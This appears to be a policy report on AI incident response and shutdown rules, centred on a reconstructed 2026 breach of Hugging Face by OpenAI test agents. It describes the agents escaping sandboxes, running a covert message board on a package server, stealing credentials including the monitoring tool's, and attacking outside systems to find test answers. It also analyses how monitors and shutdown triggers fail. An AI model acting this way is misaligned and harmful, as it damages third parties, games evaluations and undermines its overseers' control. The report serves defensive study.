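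The agencies' grounds for a shutdown are wider than their definition of an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they want shutdown policies to cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. An engineer can see that a monitor has stopped without knowing whether an attacker, an agent or a faulty cable is to blame. A company that uses these grounds as its triggers avoids the delay, described earlier, of first establishing that nobody instructed the agent. It will also shut systems down for some harmless faults, but this causes little disruption during training or testing, when no customers depend on the run, so even a low chance of a real incident justifies stopping.

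The steps after a shutdown can't shorten the incident, but they make another one less likely. The developer should preserve the weights, the logs and the actions that its controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the developer should replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. An incident during training needs extra care, according to National Law Review, because a clumsy recovery could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

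The practices do not set a clear threshold at which a loss of control becomes an emergency, a gap that Somani and colleagues identified in 2025. Each company is to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Two companies could follow all ten practices and still score the same event differently, so an official told that an incident was "severe" would have to ask what the company meant.

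Gruetzemacher's scheme uses automatic circuit breakers for small disruptions and requires senior authorisation for larger ones. The practices cover only the circuit breakers and, as voluntary guidance for laboratories, cannot determine who has the authority to shut down a cloud region.

Even within one company, stopping an AI agent may take more than switching off its machine. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services, and suggested basing containment on what the agent has permission to reach. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a further warning that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Both points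 favour automatic cut-offs that cancel an agent's credentials everywhere at once.

The practices offer much less to the organisations that agents harm. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and by his own tally the true number is probably above 80. None of the outside victims was training or testing an agent at the time. He points out that under the practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the victim to find and cancel any access the agent gained in the victim's own systems. The recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the identity systems that record which account did what. Those records are often the only evidence a victim has.

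The agencies ask laboratories to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Laboratories should also open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. These steps would speed up attribution if notice is prompt. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, according to the same executive. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim notified that late would have less than a week to save the evidence.

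The practices are too new to have a record. The agencies recommend drills, but a laboratory that runs none breaks no rule.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a shutdown power that companies could not refuse. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. The department would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the system or moving its customers to an earlier version, which would cause less disruption if the alarm proved false.

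The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
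- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Under the bill, a company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no time limit for this decision. The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible risk of one is not enough. However, the definition of an incident includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, so the Secretary could act perhaps well before any copy spreads.

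Once the Secretary gives the order, the procedure favours speed. A company may petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not rule on it within five days. The company then has until 60 days after the order to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Over a year, the larger penalty would come to $7.3 billion, far more than the smallest covered company earns from its system, though perhaps not more than the largest earns.

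The order would apply only to the company that operates the system. It would not require a cloud company to close accounts rented by escaped copies, or an internet provider to quarantine homes with infected devices. The bill would therefore help most early in an incident, while the developer can still end it on its own.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the Congress ends on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, though from January he will hold the fourth-highest post in a Democratic majority.

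### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, and press coverage linked the break-in to the bill. The breach is very unlikely to have shaped the text, since the draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors also cited the government's 12 June action against two Anthropic models.

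The main obstacle is an exclusion for tests. Each of the four kinds of covered incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation. OpenAI could argue that the entire breach was structured testing.

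The department could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers have left any such environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a court might read that phrase to include a test that went wrong. Either lawyers would have to settle this while the agents were still running, or the Secretary would have to issue the order and risk losing in court later.

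The bill also does not make clear whether the department should apply the revenue test to each model separately or treat all of a company's models as one technology. The test looks at the previous calendar year, so under the first reading every model would escape coverage in the year of its launch. One of the models involved was unreleased, which is a further problem for the coverage tests because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone and had earned nothing from it. OpenAI would have been easier to cover if the department had treated all its models as one technology.

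The department could fix part of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year. Roll Call reports that CISA would also determine which incidents count, but the bill's text gives the department no power to change the definition of a covered incident. Only Congress could change the testing exclusion.

Some exclusion is justified because laboratories deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown or hide what they are doing. Without one, a company would have to report a covered incident each time a model did so in a test. A narrower exclusion could exempt only conduct that stays inside the test environment, so the law would still cover an agent that reaches somebody else's computers.

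### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Laws in force require some companies to report incidents, with deadlines ranging from an hour to 15 days. The table shows how many copies there would be at each deadline in the earlier example, where 100 copies double every two days, if nobody had contained them.

| Rule | Deadline after the company knows of the incident | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for many others | 101 to 106 |
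| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 141 |
| | 15 days otherwise | about 18,100 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 200 |
| | 15 days for most serious incidents | about 18,100 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 283 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 566 |
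| AI Kill Switch Act, if enacted | 15 days | about 18,100 |

A company may contain an incident long before reporting it, so the last column shows the effect of delay only where containment depends on outsiders. The 15-day deadlines help people learn from an incident afterwards, but at this growth rate they are too long to help stop one. None of the rows include the time needed to detect the incident.

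Several reporting triggers are also too narrow to cover an AI system that spreads quietly. California's law includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so a system that copied itself from server to server without hurting anybody would not meet that part of the definition. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, has the provider report after establishing that its system caused the incident or reasonably likely did. Finding the cause can therefore delay the report, though not past the article's outer time limit. The Cloud Security Alliance presents the article as a new duty for 2026, but the EU has since postponed most duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

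A 2022 law known as CIRCIA should eventually require American operators of critical infrastructure to report a cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* reported that CISA was aiming to issue the final rule in September 2026 and that it might cover about 316,000 organisations. The 72 hours start when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. According to the article, firms lose hours deciding whether an event qualifies and who has the authority to say so. A playbook can settle in advance who has that authority.

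Congress may also remove some of the state deadlines. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rival bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would instead let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet published a revised text.

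### Powers in Europe and China

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power that Lieu and Moran are seeking. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

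The procedure is better suited to a dangerous product than to a fast-spreading incident. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider. It can act against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The law sets no deadlines measured in hours.

China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for, alongside disasters such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Ministries and local governments can therefore use an existing chain of command, which should save time when it is unclear who is responsible for an AI incident. The reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents cover harm from software faults as well as attacks, so operators don't need to know which caused an incident before they report it. But a general plan does not give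 engineers a method for finding and stopping a self-copying model, and fast reports to Beijing shorten the response only if someone there can act on them.

### Whom to call

The United States has had a written procedure for sharing information about AI security since January 2025, when CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It guides AI providers, developers and users in voluntarily sharing information with the agency and its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of government bodies and companies that includes the largest American cloud providers. Unlike most of the documents here, the playbook was tested. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft in the second of two exercises, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The collaborative also has a contact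 address for AI matters, though this is not a standing contact.

None of these plans, laws or bills sets up a standing contact with cloud companies for taking down a runaway AI system. The American practices call for laboratories to share lessons with their infrastructure providers. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and each vendor's duties. A developer could use such a contract to get a named person at its own cloud company to call at night, but escaped copies of its AI system may have rented machines from a different company.

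After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). It could help when an incident crosses the border and each side suspects the other of an attack. But it connects governments, so a request to a Chinese cloud company would presumably pass through officials in both capitals first. The channel will save time only if both sides staff it around the clock and test it.

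| Measure | Existing instrument | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Playbooks | NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | No |
| | China's national emergency response plan | Government bodies |
| Shutdown powers | Automatic cut-offs under the American practices | No |
| | AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is a bill in committee |
| | European Commission's power over general-purpose models | Yes, providers that place models on the EU market |
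| Standing contacts | CISA's collaboration playbook | No |
| | US–China incident channel | No company; the two governments have agreed to it |
| | Takedown contact with cloud companies | No such instrument among these documents |
| Exercises | Drills under the American practices; CISA's tabletop exercises | No |
| Reporting deadlines | Laws in California and China | Yes, the companies they cover |
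| | New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 |

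## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to detect and stop

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents misbehaving more than six weeks earlier, but the company did not connect the break-in with its own tests until a week after it ended.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but some got out and attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it stored the answers. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI's account describes no model copying itself elsewhere, so the growth formulas don't apply. The attack should also have been easy to contain, since OpenAI could end it by stopping its own tests.

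Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which gives the times of many events to the minute in UTC. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. It also let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers only 26 June to 13 July, so the main evidence for the response that followed is OpenAI's own account.

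### Warning signs in May and June

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. The note was on an internal package server, which supplies software to the sandboxes. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

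The people who led the security response in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not said which team saw it in May, or whether anyone on that team could have stopped a run. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead of "should".

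On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's duty staff correctly traced the traffic to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the network, but they let the tests continue. By the end of June, two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, but what they knew did not reach the leaders who needed it a week later.

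OpenAI acted only after the agents' heavy use of the package server made it crash late on 4 July. While repairing the server the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

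The tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. The responders had blocked the agents' known route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to the server's maker. They had not asked why the agents kept trying to get out, or whether the next set would try too. The American practices of October 2026 recommend replaying an incident before restarting, which might have raised those questions.

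### The break-in and Hugging Face's response

Over the next three days the agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July they first obtained secret credentials from a Hugging Face server. By 16:07 they were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, they used a single stolen credential to gain administrator access to several groups of servers at 22:43.

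The response would have had to be fast to limit the damage. The agents gained that wider access six and a half hours after the first command. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, and 44% of them happened that Saturday, according to noze's daily counts. A team that noticed the campaign on Sunday morning would have been too late to protect most of what the agents reached.

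The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, just under 58 hours after the first secrets were taken from the server. By then, Hugging Face's security team had cut the attacker's network access. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took at least 43 of the 58 hours, and everything after it took at most 15.

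Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, and nothing combined them into one picture in time. Hugging Face credits an AI system that sorts its alerts with eventually flagging the break-in. As one of its repairs, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had contributed to the delay.

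Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, by closing the entry points, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. But containing an attack this way protects only the victim. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where nobody was looking for them.

### Four days of contact between the two companies

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model the agents used. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to its technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the date as 16 July, citing a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Either way, the two companies were in touch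 within about a day of the disclosure.

OpenAI was calling as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data, and the contact did not reveal the source of the attack. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's own systems, but investigators saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It also said its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

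OpenAI and Hugging Face already had a way to reach each other, so a hotline alone would not have helped on 17 July. Neither knew that it held half of the evidence. If they had exchanged technical traces of the attack that day, such as server names, account names and stolen credentials, they might have identified the source up to three days earlier. That depends on when Hugging Face found OpenAI's server name in its logs, which OpenAI's account does not make clear. A victim may also hesitate to give live evidence to a company that might turn out to be the attacker.

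This suggests that a useful standing contact needs an agreement as well as a named person on each side, who may answer only the question put to them. Under the agreement, a company attacked by unknown AI agents would send its traces to every developer that tests such agents, and each developer would check them against its own logs within hours. The police could pass the traces on, but OpenAI's account of how the link emerged does not mention the police.

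Earlier attribution would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack, but it might have protected OpenAI. On 19 July, two days after the call in which someone could have recognised the agents, they took full control of a research cluster (a group of linked servers).

Safety filters on commercial AI models also delayed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and wrote that AI analysis did in hours what usually takes days. Its disclosure doesn't give the time lost to the refusals. Other companies can avoid the delay by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves before an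 attack, as Hugging Face now advises. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models.

### Where the time went

The table assigns each interval to one of the four steps. Some intervals overlap because the two companies were responding separately.

| Interval | Length | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board (12 May) until a team at OpenAI noticed (about 26 May) | 14 days | Detection |
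| Until an alert reached OpenAI's duty staff (27 June) | about 32 days | Detection |
| Until responders opened an incident (5 July) | 8 days | Decision |
| Until a rebuilt server was running (6 July) | 5 hours 26 minutes | Action |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) until OpenAI's next alert (19 July) | 11.5 days | Detection |
| Hugging Face's first loss of secrets (11 July) until its last recorded intruder action (13 July) | 58 hours | Mostly detection |
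| End of the break-in until the companies identified its source (20 July) | about a week | Attribution |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July until it began stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | Attribution and decision |
| Until OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs (20 July) | up to 30 hours | Action |

OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' separate campaign against OpenAI's own systems. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of that campaign. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, the company might not have learned of its part in the break-in until Hugging Face worked out whose server name it had found.

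The first runs were stopped on 19 July, 54 days after 26 May. Detection took about 43 of those days, and deciding how to respond took about 8. For roughly two more days, between the rebuild and the second escape, the agents had no known way out. In the second episode, from 8 to 19 July, detection took 98% of the time.

These shares depend on how one classifies the team that saw the message board in May. If its members could have stopped the runs, detection ended when they saw the board, and the next 32 days count towards the decision step, making it the longest. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone in May asked for a shutdown and had to wait for permission. The team seems not to have recognised what it saw as an emergency, and a formal power to stop the tests would not have changed that.

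Giving the duty staff more authority would probably not have changed what happened in the eight days after 27 June, although this period is the best case for such authority because the right people had the right facts. OpenAI wrote that the duty staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". This leaves it unclear whether the decision was theirs, but they did recommend against a stop. A playbook with a trigger could have made the difference, for example a rule to end the run if any agent is found using an unauthorised channel. Stopping on 27 June would have come two weeks before the break-in, but it might only have postponed it, since the agents got out again within a day or so of the restart on 7 July.

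On 19 July, waiting for approval could have delayed OpenAI's response by at most five and a half hours, the time between the alert at 12:03 and 17:37, when responders began to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, took over the underlying machine and created an administrator account. One of them solved its assigned test at 17:34. The responders may have spent the time investigating, waiting for approval or both. A government order of the kind the AI Kill Switch Act would allow could not have come sooner, because nobody in government knew whose agents they were.

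Responders stopped the tests quickly but took much longer to find every copy of the model. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six sets of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The full shutdown took ten days even though the company owned the computers and no opponent was hiding copies from it. Responders looking for copies on other people's machines should expect to miss some at first.

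### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main reform after the incident combines automated monitoring with a default of pausing the activity. The monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When they flag something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

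Under the rule, tests now stop after an alarm unless someone can show that it is false, whereas on 27 June they continued unless someone saw a reason to stop them. The threshold for pausing in the earlier inequality therefore falls close to zero, which suits a test because a needless pause does little harm. If a notification and the check that follows each take their full half-hour, the activity pauses about an hour after the monitor flags it, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

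The wording still allows the earlier mistake. Responders "are expected to" pause, which is weaker than an obligation, and OpenAI has not said what happens if they don't. It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm. The duty staff on 27 June correctly attributed their alert to a known test, and an engineer today could accept the same explanation as proof that nothing was wrong. The rule would work better if it stated that knowing the source of an alert does not make the alert false.

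The rule covers alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and is drafting separate escalation triggers that would include security signals. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Its stated long-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human decision in those cases.

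OpenAI claims that its present monitors, had they been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One reason to discount this claim is that OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the monitors should do well on that incident and may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another is that OpenAI has not said how many false pages the same monitors would have sent over those weeks, and engineers who receive many false alarms tend to dismiss the real one.

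An early page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert with a correct explanation two weeks before the break-in. Under the new rule, a page one day before the break-in would probably have been enough, because the default would have stopped the tests within an hour. The claim is therefore more persuasive for the monitors and the rule together than for the monitors alone.

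### Delays in finding and disclosing other incidents

Developers' own statements give dates for several other incidents, though the delays measure different things.

| Incident | Delay | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in an unrelated OpenAI research project used exposed credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face (26 May) | 92 days until OpenAI described it in its report | OpenAI |
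| OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four outside services during the July attack (from 9 July) | up to 19 days until OpenAI announced it | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's fourth security breach by Claude (January) | at least six months until staff discovered it in August | Anthropic's account of its transcript searches |

The first two are delays in telling the public. OpenAI may have notified the affected companies earlier, and in the second case it said on 28 July that it was still contacting them. Modal confirmed its customer's involvement the same day, after Reuters had reported it. These delays no longer affect how far the agents spread, because the runs are over. But an organisation that kept its logs for 90 days and learned of the May activity only from the August report would have deleted the relevant logs two days earlier.

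By the Mitiga executive's count, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. That delay would fit the same pattern, but the count is weaker evidence than the dates in the table.

Anthropic's January case had the longest delay of these, and the delay was in detection. The incident had already ended when it was detected, so nobody needed permission to stop it.

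## SolarWinds and Log4Shell as tests of standing US cyber coordination

After the Hugging Face break-in, two companies had to work out whom to tell and what to share while OpenAI's agents were still active. The US government settled some of these questions for cyberattacks in 2016, and two emergencies later tested its answers. In December 2020 a private firm exposed a Russian spying campaign that had entered federal agencies through software updates from a company called SolarWinds. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that developers had built into millions of systems. Between the two, the government added several new bodies and rules. The second response looks much faster, but nearly all of the difference comes from detection, in which the new bodies played no part.

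### What the government had in place

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, splits the federal response to a cyber incident into three parts that run at the same time. The FBI leads the investigation, including attribution. CISA now leads efforts to help victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. Repairs can therefore begin before anyone has identified the attacker.

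For a serious incident, the agencies can form a temporary Unified Coordination Group, which may include companies. A group can be formed if White House committees order it, if two agencies ask for it, or if there is a threat of catastrophic damage through critical infrastructure. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) also sets up a permanent committee of senior officials, the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly. The committee's chair must order a review within 30 days after a coordination group closes.

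A coordination group can't order an agency to switch anything off, but CISA can. It has standing authority to issue emergency directives, which bind federal civilian agencies and may tell them to disconnect equipment. This authority is similar to the shutdown power that the AI Kill Switch Act would create. The directives do not bind private companies or the military.

CISA announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with technology companies, in August 2021, after SolarWinds and before Log4Shell. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, but it did not meet until February 2022. Its members, officials and industry experts, studied major incidents afterwards, so the board could only shorten the response to later ones.

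### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), intruders entered the company's own network as early as January 2019. In February 2020 they hid malicious code in a file that SolarWinds included in routine updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. Once installed, the code did nothing for about two weeks to avoid notice, then began collecting information.

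Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received a compromised update. The company estimated that the intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them, and a National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The security firm FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020, seven to eight months after the first compromised update.

The government's steps from then on are easy to date.

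| Date | Step | Days after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | CISA orders agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions of Orion | 0 |
| 16 December | The government announces a Unified Coordination Group | 3 |
| 24 December | CISA releases a tool for finding hijacked accounts | 11 |
| 5 January 2021 | The group says the intruders are probably Russian | 23 |
| 15 April | Agencies name Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service | 123 |
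| By 19 April | The group dissolves | 127 |
| 14 May | CISA publishes full instructions for removing the intruders | 152 |

CISA issued its directive on 13 December, the same day FireEye published its analysis and the public learned of the attack. This is good evidence that a standing authority can let officials decide very quickly. But FireEye had found its first evidence between 13 and 42 days earlier, and GAO's timeline starts with the directive, so it does not show when officials first heard of the attack. If FireEye told them before 13 December, they may have spent several days deciding.

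The decision was also easy because Orion monitors a network but doesn't run it, so an agency could unplug it and keep working. By the earlier inequality, even weak evidence would have justified a shutdown, because a needless one would have done little harm.

Disconnecting Orion closed the intruders' entry point but did not remove those who had already moved beyond it. By December they were using legitimate credentials and accounts, which kept working when Orion was off. In April CISA therefore ordered further steps for the agencies with signs of later activity and gave them until 16 July, or 90 days from discovery, to finish removing the intruders. In August CISA was still reviewing the agencies' reports. Closing the entry point would likewise not remove an escaped AI agent that had stolen credentials.

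When GAO asked what had helped, three officials from the coordination group's agencies said that working with companies had made the response more efficient, partly because the companies could show how large the incident was. Officials from three of the group's four agencies praised its regular meetings, which were daily at first. These are the opinions of people who ran the response, and GAO did not compare it with the response to an incident that had no such group. The group formed three days after the order to disconnect, so it can't have sped up detection or that decision.

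Their complaints are more specific, and GAO could check some of them against written reports. Information sharing was slow because police, intelligence agencies and companies worked under different secrecy rules. Two officials wanted a shared channel other than email. One of them, an intelligence official, said staff had passed on information by hand that should have been sent automatically.

The largest obstacle was missing logs. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Even an agency with 180 days of logs may have had no record of its own infection, because on the date of the directive those logs went back only to mid-June 2020, after SolarWinds had stopped distributing the bad updates. Of the 12 agencies that sent GAO their lessons learned, eight said that gaps in network and log coverage had prevented a quick response.

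CISA also asked agencies whether they had enough data to tell what had happened on their networks over the previous 180 days. Of 23 large civilian agencies, 11 said yes and six said no. Fourteen of the 23 reported no unusual activity, but that is reassuring only for agencies that had logs to check.

### Log4Shell

Log4j records what a program does. A feature that a volunteer proposed in 2013 let it fetch and run code from an address in a log message. An attacker who could get the right line of text into a log could therefore take over the machine. The flaw was in published software for years before anyone reported it.

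The dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Elapsed time is counted from 9 December 2021, when the flaw became public.

| Date | Event | Time from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021, 07:51 UTC | An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reports the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j | 15 days before |
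| 29 November | Apache's work on a fix becomes visible on a public website | 10 days before |
| 1 December | First known use of the flaw, consistent with testing of the engineer's example | 8 days before |
| 9 December, 14:06 UTC | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat | Same day |
| 9 December | One technology company sees a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines | Under 2 hours |
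| 10 December | Apache releases a fix, and CISA issues a warning and lists the flaw as one that agencies must repair | 1 day |
| 13 December | CISA opens a website and a public list of affected products | 4 days |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency directive | 8 days |
| 31 December | Two weeks from the directive, the time agencies had to deal with the flaw | 22 days |

Apache had 15 days' warning and used the time to write a fix, but it develops software in public, so the repair could alert attackers. A Chinese security firm published an attack, with parts of it hidden, on 9 December. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version Apache released on 6 December, though it could not confirm this. The Board suggested that open-source projects may need to issue warnings when they start on a fix.

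Attackers began exploiting Log4Shell within hours of its disclosure, and the government responded within a day. But CISA's warning came amid a great deal of other advice, and many responders first heard of the flaw on Twitter. Apache replaced its first fix on 14 December after researchers found a second flaw, then released two more versions by the end of the month. An emergency directive on 10 December telling agencies to install the first fix would have been out of date four days later. The week CISA waited before issuing its directive was therefore not entirely wasted, although CISA could have ordered agencies to take exposed systems offline in the meantime.

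By then the JCDC was running. By CISA's count, members gave it 17 analyses of the threat days before the companies published them. CISA also opened channels on the messaging service Slack for companies and government agencies, giving officials the shared channel they had lacked a year before. One member told the Board that these were useful early on. The early analyses are the clearest gain in speed that anyone has attributed to the JCDC, but they show only that CISA learned about the threat sooner. The Board did not work out how much sooner any machine was safe as a result.

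The organisations that responded best to Log4Shell knew where they used Log4j, had the staff to act, and had practised their processes for assessing risk. Most organisations did not know where they used it, because Log4j is often part of a product that is itself built into another product, and Apache keeps no list of users. Some governments and companies had hoped that software bills of materials, which list a program's components, would help. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used them, and none reported finding Log4j that way.

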